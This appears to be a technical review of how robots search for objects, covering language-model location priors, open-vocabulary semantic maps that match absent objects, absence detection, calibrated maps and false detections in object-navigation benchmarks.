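The planner beat the model's own choices in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemini with a prompt that didn't describe the house, so the quality of the probabilities matters as well as the arithmetic. The simulation also made searching instant, with objects appearing as soon as the robot arrived, so it didn't test the trade-off in the scissors example between slowly searching a drawer and quickly glancing at the counter.

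### Choosing a direction in an unfamiliar building

In object navigation, a robot must find an object of a named kind in an unfamiliar building and stop near it. It starts without a list of containers. It builds a map as it moves and chooses between frontiers, the edges between explored and unexplored space.

LGX, an early system from Dorbala, Mullen and Manocha's *Can an Embodied Agent Find Your "Cat-shaped Mug"?* (2023), used a simpler version of this choice. The robot turned in a full circle and took photographs. A detector listed the objects in them, and GPT-3 chose which one the robot should head towards. The robot moved in that direction and repeated the process. A second detector checked every photograph for the target, and the search stopped when that detector's confidence was high enough. GPT-3 gave a single name without a probability, and the prompt did not record where the robot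 had already been. In a variant that used captions instead of object names, the robot sometimes went back and forth between opposite directions.

Other systems score the frontiers themselves. According to Miura's *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), ESC (2023) ranks them using soft rules based on common-sense links between the target, the objects seen so far and the likely room type. L3MVN (2023) uses a language model to estimate which frontier is most likely to lead to the target. VLFM (2024) uses a vision-language model to score how well each camera view matches the target. It adds the scores to the map, and the robot drives to the frontier with the highest value.

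*Schrödinger's Navigator* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares navigation systems on HM3D, a set of scanned buildings used in simulation. ESC found the target in 39.2% of runs, L3MVN in 50.4%, VLFM in 52.5%, and ImagineNav++, the best earlier system in the comparison, in 62.5%.

One recent successor, *CMAR-search* (2026), combines frontiers with containers. Its language model receives a list of rooms, areas and containers and can choose an area to inspect. If the target is a sugar jar, the model infers that the jar is probably in a storage area or the kitchen and picks an area there. The robot then checks all the containers in that area, opening closed ones if it can. Choosing an area requires a less precise prior than naming one cupboard, and the kitchen photographs suggest that even people are poor at naming the right cupboard.

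Miura tested how well language models predict where objects are in a room. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, each wrote 200 layouts for each of four room types, and Miura turned the layouts into a probability map for each kind of object. A simulated search then opened squares in scans of real rooms, starting with the most probable. Without a map, the search opened about 50% of the room before it reached the target. With the models' maps, it opened between 42.5% and 48.7%, depending on the model and the room type. With a map built from other real rooms of the same type, it opened between 20.9% and 34.7%.

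The models' maps also gave zero probability to the square that held the target in 52% of searches with Qwen's maps and 73% with Gemma's. The search reached those squares only after opening all the others. Blurring the maps, so that squares near a guess also received some probability, shortened both models' searches, but by less than two thirds as much as real layouts did. Miura recommends language models for linking objects to rooms, and real layouts, where available, for positions within a room.

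### Opening things to look inside

Some systems can't represent an object in a closed container. IPPON, a navigation system from 2024, gives the inside of a closed cupboard zero probability of holding the target object because no viewpoint can reveal it. *Knowing Where to Look* (Agarwal, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives such spaces a positive probability and lets a two-armed robot open cabinets and drawers.

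Their system divides the room into small cubes and gives each one a starting probability of containing the target, based on what the camera has seen. This probability is about 0.30 if something blocked the view of the cube, 0.10 if the robot has not looked there yet, 0.02 if a different object fills the cube, and 0.001 if the camera saw that it was empty. For each object in view, a VLM then estimates the probability that it is the target, contains it or hides it. The system combines the two probabilities by multiplying their odds. If the VLM gives a closed drawer 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the probability inside the drawer rises from 0.30 to about 0.63.

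The robot then chooses the action, such as moving to a new viewpoint or opening a container, that would reveal the places with the highest total probability of containing the target. If no remaining action could reveal the target, the robot ends the search and reports that the object is not available.

The system asks the VLM for a new estimate whenever the robot sees the drawer from a sufficiently different position, and it treats each estimate as separate evidence. Three estimates of 0.8 would raise the probability to about 0.96 before the robot had opened anything. This is a weakness because the later estimates may only repeat the model's expectation about drawers. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring views from almost the same position, but the VLM can repeat the same expectation from any angle.

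The team compared the system with two alternatives in a real room with an office area and a pantry area. The first alternative used geometry alone and explored the largest hidden spaces. The second used a language model to choose actions from a list of the objects seen so far. Each of the three systems had 16 trials.

| Where the target was | Belief search | Geometry only | Language-model planner |
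|---|---|---|---|
| In plain sight | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| In a pile of similar things | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| In a closed container | 4/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Fallen on the floor | 2/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 14/16 | 8/16 | 7/16 |

The overall differences are statistically significant, but four trials per row are too few to say much about any single row.

In one trial, the target was duct tape in an office drawer, and the robot started facing the snacks. The belief search looked towards the unexplored office twice and then opened the right drawer. The geometry-only system opened the pantry cabinet and the wrong drawer and ran out of time. The language-model planner examined objects it already knew about and then picked up the wrong thing. It made a similar mistake when looking for a book, opening the snack drawer and the kitchen cabinet and inspecting both tables without reaching the bookshelf. A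 planner that chooses from a list of known objects can easily neglect the part of the room it has not seen.

A robot may also fail to open a container. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark for robots that search and inspect, includes containers with hinged lids, sliding lids and latches, and some that do not open at all. A failed attempt to open a box, like a look in the wrong direction, should not change the estimated probability that the object is inside.

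### When the expected place is wrong

In an early example from LGX, a reasonable expectation led a robot to the wrong room. Dorbala and colleagues ran a real-world test with target objects in a kitchen, living room, bedroom and office. The robot had to leave its starting room, then choose a room from the hallway using a list of common objects in each. An olive-coloured jacket was in the bedroom, but GPT-3 usually expected it to be near the desk, which was in the office. Across all targets, the robot chose the wrong room in 20.8% of trials.

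The guess was reasonable, since a jacket could easily be left over an office chair. The larger problem was that the robot had no second guess with a probability attached. The test also counted a wrong room as a failure, so a robot that would have tried the bedroom next got no credit for it.

Even so, GPT-3's guesses helped in this test. LGX succeeded in 54.2% of trials, against 27.8% for a robot that used the same detector but explored frontiers without GPT-3. In simulated apartments, where the target was usually within ten metres, the rates were much closer, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The robot moved at random when GPT-3 gave no usable answer, and how often that happened depended on the prompt's wording. Yet a prompt that got usable answers 71% of the time led to slightly more successes than one that got them 99% of the time, which suggests that GPT-3's choices mattered little in those apartments.

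Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested a more careful method on a four-legged robot in a university building. The method extends VLFM by giving each detected object a probability for each room type. A frontier scores highly if the objects near it tend to be in the same types of room as the target. The robot searched six times for each of 11 kinds of object and succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% for the same method in simulation.

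The search for a fridge worked as intended. At first the robot had seen only general office objects, and all the frontier scores were low. It turned towards a laboratory when that frontier's score rose to 22.5%, then changed course as the laboratory's score fell and the kitchen side's rose. It detected the fridge soon afterwards.

The robot failed in all 18 trials with a microwave, a projector or a whiteboard marker as the target. Only the marker failures clearly show the limits of the prior. Five of the six marker trials ran out of time. In one of these, no frontier scored above about 9%, and small changes in the scores sent the robot back and forth across the same junction between distant hallways. Markers turn up in many kinds of room, so a list of nearby objects is little help in predicting where one might be.

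The projector's failures had a different cause. In five of its six trials, the robot stopped at something that wasn't a projector, and it made the same mistake in two of the microwave's trials. Microwaves are among the objects most strongly associated with a particular room, so the prior probably doesn't explain the microwave failures. The building was also difficult because a laboratory full of chairs and tables took up about half of the space.

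In *Schrödinger's Navigator*, when an obstacle blocks the robot's view, a generative model produces 3D scenes of the hidden space as it might look from the left, from the right and from above. A segmentation model labels the objects in these scenes, and the system raises the map value of places near an imagined target. It gives imagined targets half the weight of observed ones, and the imagined scenes affect only where the robot goes next.

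He and colleagues report that the generated scenes sometimes contain the target when it isn't there, although they don't count how often. The detector can't catch this error, because it is looking at a picture that really does contain the object. How much weight the system gave to imagination made a large difference on HM3D:

| Weight on real observations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% (no imagination) | 55.3% |
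| 80% | 59.5% |
| 60% | 68.2% |
| 20% | 49.7% |

Giving imagined scenes a moderate weight added almost 13 percentage points, but weighting them heavily was worse than not using them. On a real robot, the full system found 23 of 30 objects in ordinary scenes, against 22 for a comparison system without imagined scenes. When furniture or other obstacles hid targets or hazards, the full system succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and the comparison system in 11.

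### Typical and unusual homes

Priors save a lot of searching when objects are where people expect them. In experiments by Paudel and colleagues, the planner travelled 25% to 39% less than a robot that always went to the nearest container. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) reports a larger gain of 59.9% over the same kind of baseline, using location probabilities learned from labelled homes. Both tests used homes generated by ProcTHOR, which mostly puts objects in conventional places. In *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026), a drone that looked for a computer mouse near desks and monitors found it every time, while a drone that systematically swept the area found it 75% of the time.

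The benefit seems to depend on the kind of object. In *3DGSNav* (2026), most of the reasoning failures involved targets without a usual place, such as plants, and almost none involved beds, toilets or televisions. *RTNav* (2026) had more success with couches, refrigerators and pianos than with hangers and flowerpots. But furniture that belongs in one room also tends to be large and easy to spot, which complicates the comparison. RTNav did poorly on televisions, even though they have a usual place.

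There is less evidence on unusual homes. *User-Centric Object Navigation* (Wang, Zhu and Dong, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which objects are placed according to a household's habits, such as leaving coffee beans beside the kettle. GPT-4 wrote the habits, and people judged almost all of the placements to be consistent with them. A version of LGX with GPT-4, given perfect labels for the objects in view, found 25.1% of targets without being told the habits and 30.6% when the prompt included relevant ones. L3MVN found 10.6%, and habits did not help it.

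The team attributes the low scores to common sense failing in these homes. That is probably part of the explanation, but L3MVN's 50.4% on HM3D isn't a fair comparison, because HM3D has six target categories while the new benchmark has 489 and puts some targets in closed containers. The benchmark has no runs with the same objects in their usual places, so it doesn't show how much the unusual placement lowered the scores. The gain of 5.5 points shows only how much a description of the household's habits helped one system.

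The real-robot tests by Agarwal and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because the room and the robot stayed the same. The belief search succeeded in all 12 trials with targets in ordinary places and in two of four with targets on the floor. Both failures involved a glue bottle in a small gap beside the office drawer. The gap was not part of any object, so the VLM did not score it, and the robot prioritized actions that would reveal larger spaces.

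A better test would move the same object between usual and unusual places and change nothing else. *ECHO* (2026), a dataset about people carrying objects, grades destinations in a way that could be used for this. It rates each one as typical, plausible or atypical, based on how often such objects appear in that kind of room and on that kind of surface in scanned buildings.

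## Semantic maps that return a match for objects that are not there

A robot that has already toured a home can look up where things are instead of guessing, if it has a semantic map. This kind of map records both what objects are and where they are. Early semantic maps held only a fixed list of categories. Users can search an open-vocabulary map with any phrase, such as "the red fruit bowl", even if nobody planned for fruit bowls. But many of these maps return the closest match for every request, even when the home doesn't contain the object.

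### Building and searching the map

Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, describe a typical way to build such a map. The robot moves through the rooms, taking colour and depth images and recording the camera's position for each. The software then processes every image in four steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines each region that looks like a separate object, without naming it.
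2. An image encoder turns each region into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its appearance and meaning. Gu's team used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a matching description get similar embeddings.
3. The depth readings place the region's pixels in the room, which gives a cloud of 3D points.
4. The software compares the cloud with the objects already in the map. If one is similar enough in position and embedding, it merges the two and averages their embeddings. Otherwise it adds a new object.

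Other maps store the embeddings differently. In *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (2022), Huang, Mees and colleagues put them in a top-down grid and averaged those in the same cell. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025) describes the same method. For *CLIP-Fields* (2022), Shafiullah, Paxton and colleagues trained a small neural network to output an embedding for any point in the room.

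To find a kettle, the robot passes the word "kettle" through CLIP's text encoder, which produces an embedding t. It then compares t with each stored embedding v, often by cosine similarity:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|)

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The robot drives to the entry with the highest value. Shafiullah's team used this rule with only the formula's numerator, the dot product, as did Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) in *OK-Robot*, a system that fetches objects in real homes.

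### Why the best match can be a vase

This rule always returns a place, even when the object is absent, because any list of scores has a highest one. Rejecting matches below a cut-off does not always fix this, because the scores for present and absent objects can overlap. The scores in this table are illustrative.

| Home | Request | Best match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which has no kettle | Kettle | A vase | 0.24 |
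| B | Kettle | The kettle | 0.25 |
| B | Wooden spoon | The spoon, half hidden in a jar | 0.22 |

A cut-off of 0.245 rejects the vase and accepts the kettle, but it also rejects the spoon. Lowering the cut-off to 0.21 accepts the spoon but sends the robot to the vase.

A cut-off that works for one system may also fail for another. *Clio* (2024), a mapping system that keeps the objects relevant to a robot's tasks, needed a higher cut-off of 0.26 after switching to a different CLIP model, because the new model gave higher scores to both relevant and irrelevant pairs. *3D Feature Distillation with Object-Centric Priors* (2024) reports a best cut-off of 0.95 in one set-up and 0.7 in another.

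False matches also become more likely as the map grows. Suppose each irrelevant entry independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the cut-off for a given request. The chance of at least one false match is 18% with 20 entries and 87% with 200. A cut-off chosen in a test room with few objects may therefore be too low for a full house.

Some false matches come from related objects. In a kitchen test by Shafiullah's team, the robot went to the microwave when asked for the toaster oven, and to the dishwasher when told "wash my hand". Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *DynaMem* that a map of this kind might also match an object of the wrong colour, such as a blue bowl for "red bowl".

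Mapping errors can have the same effect. In the CLIP-Fields tests, an object detector had labelled a patch of floor as a table, and the robot later went to that patch when asked for a table. If the software merges a vase with the teapot beside it, the averaged embedding may match "kettle" better than either object did alone. A top-down grid can mix a lamp with the table under it. A picture of a kettle on a calendar should also produce a false match, because the segment does show a kettle. Depth data could reveal that the picture is flat, but the search compares only embeddings.

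### What the early tests left out

Most of the early studies measured how well a map located things that were there.

| Study | Test | Errors | Requests for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | 364 goals in simulated homes | Missed 41% of goals | None |
| Shafiullah and colleagues, 2022 | 20 requests in a real kitchen | 4 wrong places | None |
| Gu and colleagues, 2023 | Labels of mapped objects in seven rooms | About 29% wrong | None |
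| Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024 | 171 fetching trials in ten homes | 9.3% failed because the map returned the wrong object | None |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Recorded scenes from nine places | 29.4% wrong | Included, but not scored separately |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The 41% also includes navigation errors, since a robot with a perfect map still missed 15% of the goals. The last column matters more here. In the first four studies, a robot could succeed only by reaching an object, so a map was not penalized for always returning a match.

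The OK-Robot failures also show that the matching was unstable. Searching the map for "grey eye glass box" failed, but searching for "grey eyeglass box" succeeded. Because one space in the wording can change the result, a failed search is a poor basis for deciding that an object is absent.

### Contrasting the request with other labels

One repair is to compare how well the request and other descriptions fit the same map entry. Huang and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2022 by adding "other" to the list of labels. A cell counts as a kettle only if "kettle" fits it better than every other label, including "other", so the search can return nothing.

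Later systems use several generic phrases. *SparseLGS* (2024) gives a formula based on an earlier system, LERF, where c stands for each of the phrases "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture":

relevancy = the lowest value, over all c, of exp(v · t) / (exp(v · t) + exp(v · c))

The result is above 0.5 only if the request fits the entry better than every generic phrase does. In the illustrative home without a kettle, the vase scored 0.24 for "kettle". If the highest-scoring generic phrase gets 0.22, the vase still passes as a kettle. The label "vase" would score higher, perhaps 0.30, and expose the error, but it is not on the generic list.

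*LERF* (2023) reports that a request for kiwis strongly matched plums, although there were no kiwis in the scene. Match scores were high for detailed descriptions such as "blue dish soap" and among the lowest for a wooden spoon that the camera had rarely seen up close in a cluttered scene.

In a segmentation test, the 3D feature distillation study found that using the names of other things in the scene as contrasts worked 7.6% better than using generic phrases and 12.6% better than using no contrasts. A robot using this method in a home needs a reliable list of what the home contains. The test also measured how well the system picked out an object's points, which is easier than deciding whether the object exists.

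### Looking again at the stored images

Another fix is to check the map's match against the original image. DynaMem links each small cube of space to the latest image that showed it. The robot finds the best-matching cube, then runs the object detector OWL-v2 on the linked image. If the detector doesn't find the requested object, the system returns "object not found".

The DynaMem benchmark includes requests for objects that the robot has not yet seen or that someone has since removed, and "not found" is the only correct answer to these. The full system answered 70.6% of all requests correctly. Accuracy fell to 59.2% without the detector check, but only to 66.8% without the minimum similarity score. Five people averaged 81.9%. The published scores combine present and absent objects, so they don't give the system's accuracy on absent objects alone.

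The team also gave a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to 60 stored images and asked it for the last one that showed the object, or "None" if no image did. It scored 67.3%, which rose to 74.5% when they used the map to choose three images for it to inspect.

*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) measured performance on absent objects separately. The study used scans of apartments, and 30% of the requests named something that was not there. Each method retrieved five stored images, using either CLIP embeddings or written captions, and then chose one or rejected them all. The detector was SAM3, which estimates whether the named object is in an image before trying to outline it. The language model was Gemma 3 12B.

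| Method | Absent objects rejected | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Best CLIP match, no check | 0% | 81.2% |
| Language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM3 checks five images found by CLIP | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| SAM3 checks five images found by caption | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model reads the captions and SAM3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM3 checks every stored image | 67.6% | 72.5% |

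The language model did poorly on absent objects partly because its instructions let it infer objects that a caption didn't mention. If a caption lists a sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may conclude that there is dish soap. This helped it find more of the objects that were there, but it also let assumptions about which objects usually appear together influence a step that was supposed to check for them. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

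Checking every image rejected absent objects less reliably than checking five, because each extra image gave the detector another chance to make a mistake. On the team's robot, with about 450 stored images, checking them all took three minutes, while checking five took two seconds.

The team then repeated the comparison with 36 requests in a set of university rooms. The caption-and-SAM3 method found 18 of the 21 present objects and returned one false match among the 15 absent ones. The team reported a rejection rate of 94.1%, but one error in 15 gives 93.3%, so they may have counted some cases differently. Such a small discrepancy can't explain the gap between 8.5% and 92.5% in the main test.

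The method with the highest rejection rate missed more than a third of the objects that were present. Suppose that 5 of 100 requests name an absent object, as in the example in Section 2. The method would correctly report about five objects as missing, but it would fail to find about 34 that were there, nearly always replying "not found". Only about one in eight of its "not found" replies would be right. A robot that gets this reply should therefore look around rather than tell the user that the object is gone. SAM3 missed more objects when the request was a description such as "backpack by the couch", so a simpler wording might be worth trying first.

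### Maps that go out of date

A stored photograph only proves that an object was there when the robot took the picture. If someone has since moved the mug, both the map and the image check will still point to the old place.

OK-Robot built its map from one phone scan and never updated it. Liu, Guo and colleagues compared it with DynaMem in three real rooms, moving objects between rounds. OK-Robot completed 30% of 30 fetching tasks, and in 53.3% it failed because it couldn't find an object that had moved. DynaMem completed 70%, and 6.7% of its trials failed because objects had moved.

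DynaMem removes old entries by checking whether the camera can see through them. Suppose the map has a mug 1.2 metres away, and the camera now sees the wall behind it at 1.8 metres. Nothing blocks the view where the mug should be, so the software deletes the entry. If an open door blocks the view at 0.8 metres, the entry stays. The rule applies only within two metres because depth readings get noisier with distance. In the benchmark, removing old entries raised the score from 67.8% to 70.6%.

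An entry can still stay wrong until the robot revisits the place. DynaMem therefore also records when it last saw each place and can send the robot back to the ones it saw longest ago. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (2025) adds a language model that guesses, for each class of object, whether people usually move it. The robot uses these guesses to help decide which parts of the map to check again. The system also keeps a separate list of objects it has found to be gone, so it can distinguish them from objects it never saw.

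Gu and colleagues added a check on arrival. When their robot went to fetch a grey NASA shirt, a vision-language model did not detect it at the mapped place, and a language model then suggested looking in the laundry bag. With this check, an outdated entry leads to a search like those in Section 3.

### What a calibrated map guarantees

A similarity score has no fixed meaning, but labelled examples can show how far to trust it. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way for a robot that must keep different distances from different things. The robot's map gives every square of ground a probability for each of five classes: person, car, truck, tree and free space. The paper replaces the most likely class with a set of plausible classes, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cut-off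 for including a class from labelled examples.

The team ran the mapping software in 50 simulated environments where they knew the true labels. In each one they recorded the lowest probability that the map gave to a true label in any square at any point along ten sample routes. They then set the cut-off so that, in a chosen share of new environments, every square's set of labels would include the true one. The robot keeps the largest distance that any label in the set requires, such as four metres for a person and half a metre for a tree.

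The table shows the results in 61 new environments with a target of 90%.

| Labels the planner used | All true labels included | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 90.2% | 96.7% |
| Sets based on the map's own probabilities | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Likeliest label only | 10.2% | 65.6% |

The middle column uses a strict measure, since one wrong square at any moment makes the whole environment count as a failure. The calibrated sets also made the robot cautious, and its average route was 71.7 metres long, compared with 48.9 metres with the most likely labels.

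The guarantee assumes that new environments resemble the calibration ones, nothing moves, and every object belongs to a listed class. It covers only squares the robot has measured. When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dawn and dusk light, the share of environments where every true label was included fell from 90.2% to 80.3%.

Neither this study nor the later related study below tested whether a requested object exists, but the guarantee is relevant to that question. Suppose someone calibrated a household map at 90%, with "kettle" on its list of labels. If no set includes "kettle", the robot has good reason to report that there is no kettle in the places it has measured, because the map would overlook one in at most 10% of homes. But if the vase's set is "vase, jug, kettle", the robot learns only that it can't rule out a kettle. The guarantee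 limits how often the true label is missing but puts no limit on false labels, so a map that put every label in every set would meet any target.

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to open-vocabulary maps. It calibrates the distance between a cell's embedding and a label's embedding, which doesn't change when the list of labels grows. The list starts empty, and a stronger model or a person adds labels during the run, after a delay. The system loosens the cut-off each time the true label is missing from the sets and tightens it each time the label is there.

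In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the most likely label was correct 58.1% of the time, while the sets of possible labels included the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. In 2,195 simulated runs, the robot ended up too close to a hazard in 25.5% of runs with an ordinary obstacle map, 13.1% with the most likely label, and 9.8% with the sets. However, the robot reached its targets more often with the most likely label than with the sets, in 18.4% of runs compared with 13.8%.

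The formal guarantee is a long-run average that requires correct labels from the stronger model or person, and it begins only once the true label is on the list. If the robot meets a glass table before anyone has added that label, the set may be empty, and the robot then keeps only its ordinary clearance. The set may also contain a wrong label that is close enough.

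## Navigation robots that report finding a target that is not there

To find an object, a robot must choose where to look, recognise the object when it appears on camera, and decide when it is close enough to stop. If it misidentifies what it sees, it may drive up to a footstool and report that it has found the chair.

### How a search episode ends

In an object-navigation episode, as *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a robot looking for a chair must stop near one before it runs out of steps. The limit is often 500 steps, each a short move forward or a turn. *F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, 2026) divides an episode into stages. The robot explores until its detector reports a possible chair, then estimates the object's position and drives closer. Some systems then check the candidate again. If the robot accepts the candidate, it stops and the episode ends. Otherwise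 it goes back to exploring.

The robot scores a point only if it stops near a real chair. It scores zero whether it stops at the footstool or runs out of steps. The usual task also guarantees that the building contains a target, so the robot has no option to report "not found".

Under these rules, a robot that stops at the wrong object scores no worse than one that never finds the target. Suppose a robot looking for a chair has 20 steps left and faces an object with a 10% chance of being one, while searching further has a 5% chance of success. Stopping is better for the score, although it will be wrong nine times in ten. As the steps run out, the chance of finding a better candidate falls to zero, so it makes sense to stop at any candidate. Few robots calculate this explicitly, but a developer who tunes a detector for the highest success rate builds in the same preference. In a home, the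 person who asked for a chair would probably rather hear that the robot isn't sure.

### Small error rates over many frames

The detector runs on one camera frame after another, and a single false alarm can end the episode. If each frame has a probability f of a false alarm and the n frames are independent, then:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each frame and its errors are independent, a robot that processes 500 frames has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of about one false alarm in 10,000 frames.

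Neighbouring frames, like repeated photographs from one spot, are not independent. Suppose the 500 frames form 50 groups of ten, and the detector gives the same answer throughout each group. The robot then has only 50 independent chances to go wrong, and the probability of at least one false alarm falls to about 5%. Waiting for two frames in a row to agree would cut the risk from 39% to about 0.05% if the frames were independent, but it leaves the grouped risk at about 5% because each false alarm lasts for ten frames.

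Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, measured how often repeated looks agree. Their four-legged robot returned six times to each of eight places from which its camera could see a target. Consecutive visits gave the same result 90% of the time, compared with about 50% if the looks had been independent. The results were detections and misses of a real object, but false alarms probably show the same dependence. Consecutive video frames should agree even more often, because the robot left and came back between looks.

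False alarms also tend to cluster on particular objects. *ZONDA* (2026) gives the example of a robot mistaking a small radio for a television. A radio that looks like a television in one frame may look like one in many, so the number of lookalikes the robot passes may matter more than the number of frames. The risk of a false alarm is greatest when the target is absent, because no real target ends the search before the robot has passed every lookalike in the building.

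### How often a wrong detection decides the outcome

*Decide Before You Move* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count. The robot is given the positions of the walls and large furniture in advance, and a diffusion model, a type of generative model, plans its whole search route before it moves. The robot succeeded in 422 of 600 simulated episodes (70.3%), which used six kinds of target, including ovens, potted plants and vases.

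In 115 of the 178 failed episodes, the robot's last estimate of the target's position was more than a metre from any real target, or the system could not work out a position. In 72 of these, the robot stopped at the mistaken object. There were only 30 episodes in which the robot never detected a target. Wrong detections account for nearly two thirds of the failures, and the planned route for very few.

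To separate searching from recognising, the team replaced the detector with labels from the scene's annotations and kept the same route planner. Success rose to 82.5%. A stricter detector also seems to help. When the robot had less information about the furniture, it succeeded in 64.3% of episodes if it ignored detections scoring below 0.7, and in 59.5% if it accepted anything above 0.3. These figures come from two separate comparisons that the team didn't design to test the cut-off.

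False detections also caused 57.7% to 64.9% of the failures of *MarvisNav* (2026) on three benchmarks. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023) analyzed 100 failures. The robot had stopped at a wrong object in 19 of them, and poor exploration was the most common cause. Recognition may have become the main obstacle as exploration improved, but the systems differ too much for a firm comparison.

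Robots also make the opposite mistake of passing the target without stopping. Liu, Tian and colleagues trained a model to turn camera images directly into movements by imitating recorded searches. It came within 25 centimetres of a target in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. When they gave the same model the true list of objects in view and the true distance to the target, success rose to 89% and wrong stops disappeared.

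They then tested how well other models could supply the list of objects. The table shows the results, as percentages, when the distance was always correct. F1 measures the whole list and falls when a model misses objects or adds ones that the scene's labels don't contain.

| Model listing the objects | Visible targets reported | F1 for all objects | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2 | 48.6 | 66.0 |
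| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7 | 57.8 | 72.9 |
| The team's own model | 77.9 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 58.6 | 81.4 |
| True labels | – | – | 91.1 |

GPT-6 Luna detected more of the visible targets than Liu, Tian and colleagues' own model, but a robot using it succeeded less often. The team attributes this to Luna's false positives, which outweighed the extra targets it detected. GPT-6 Astra missed so few targets that it succeeded more often than the team's model, but it took at least nine seconds per step, compared with one second for that model.

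### Correct stops that count as failures

Some apparent false detections are mistakes in the benchmark. To score a stop, the software measures the robot's distance from viewpoints around the labelled targets. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which Claude Opus 5.5 steered a simulated robot to a television and stopped in front of it. That television was unlabelled and the nearest labelled one was 11.3 metres away, so the episode counted as a failure. In another episode, the robot stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but the accepted viewpoints were on the island's other sides.

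The model failed in 63 of 300 episodes across three benchmarks. In 39 of the failures, the target was visible when the robot stopped, in 16 the robot had not finished searching, and in only five it had gone to the wrong target. The team therefore added a second score, which also counts a stop as a success if the target appears in any of the last three images. The table shows both scores, in per cent, for the model and for a human volunteer who used the same controls.

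| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5, position only | Claude Opus 5.5, position or visibility | Volunteer, position only | Volunteer, position or visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, version 1 | 80 | 92 | 85 | 97 |
| HM3D, version 2 | 88 | 92 | 89 | 93 |
| MP3D | 69 | 88 | 71 | 85 |

On each benchmark, the volunteer believed that more than 95% of the searches had succeeded. That makes the standard score look too low, but the second score is probably too high. It counts a target on the far side of a room as found, even if the robot never approached it. Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the target was visible, and no person checked its answers. If both instances mistook the same radio for a television, a false detection would count as a success.

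Liu, Tian and colleagues checked episodes by hand in a benchmark that uses many object names in the HM3D buildings, and dropped 23% of the episodes because of labelling errors. Some targets had no label. Other labels named the wrong object, so a robot could score only by making the same mistake. The benchmark also required an exact match between names, so a stop at a couch labelled "sofa" failed. After the team merged 2,408 names into 540 classes and removed the faulty episodes, their system's score rose from 53.9% to 69.6%, and the score of the search program that had generated its training examples rose from 72% to 96%.

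*PIRLNav* (2023) reviewed 592 failures by hand and found that in 27% of them the robot had stopped at a correct object that was not labelled. *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs for Embodied Agent Navigation* (2025) estimates that flaws in the data cap the score on HM3D at about 89%. According to *FOM-Nav* (2025), the second version of HM3D has better labels.

Published counts of false detections may be too high because some objects that are present are missing from the labels. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports false positives in 19.7% of episodes on MP3D and 8.8% on HM3D, and attributes them partly to missing labels and partly to lookalikes, such as a sofa that resembles a bed from an extreme angle. Some of the 115 wrong detections that Feng and colleagues counted may also have been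 correct, since they found that two sets of labels for the same buildings disagreed. In one building, the labels used to judge success include a clock, but the labels used to simulate a perfect detector do not. The ordinary detector succeeded in 32 of the 57 clock searches there, and the simulated perfect detector succeeded in none.

Labelling errors don't explain everything, though. On the episodes that remained after the audit by Liu, Tian and colleagues, their system still scored 22 points lower than the same system given true labels.

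### Taking a second look

Many systems check a candidate before they stop. *ReMemNav* (2026) sends the image that seems to show the target back to the VLM, and the robot begins its final approach only if the second answer confirms the first. *ZONDA* keeps the clearest near and distant views of each candidate and gives them to a VLM together, so the surroundings can help it tell a radio from a television. The robot in *SOR-Nav* (2026) collects several supporting observations, turns its camera towards the candidate on arrival and takes a new image. If that image doesn't support the match, the robot resumes searching.

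The accuracy of the check varies with the model. In simulated tests by Mirghasemi and Taheri, decisions about candidates were correct 91% of the time with GPT-4o and 73% with YOLO-World, a smaller detector, although the systems also differed in how they explored. Checking targets can have only a small effect on success. The system in *ERA* (2026) succeeded in 70.1% of episodes on HM3D with its target checks and 67.6% without them. Most of the gain came from correcting the target's estimated position, while the conditions the robot had to meet before stopping added only 0.3 points.

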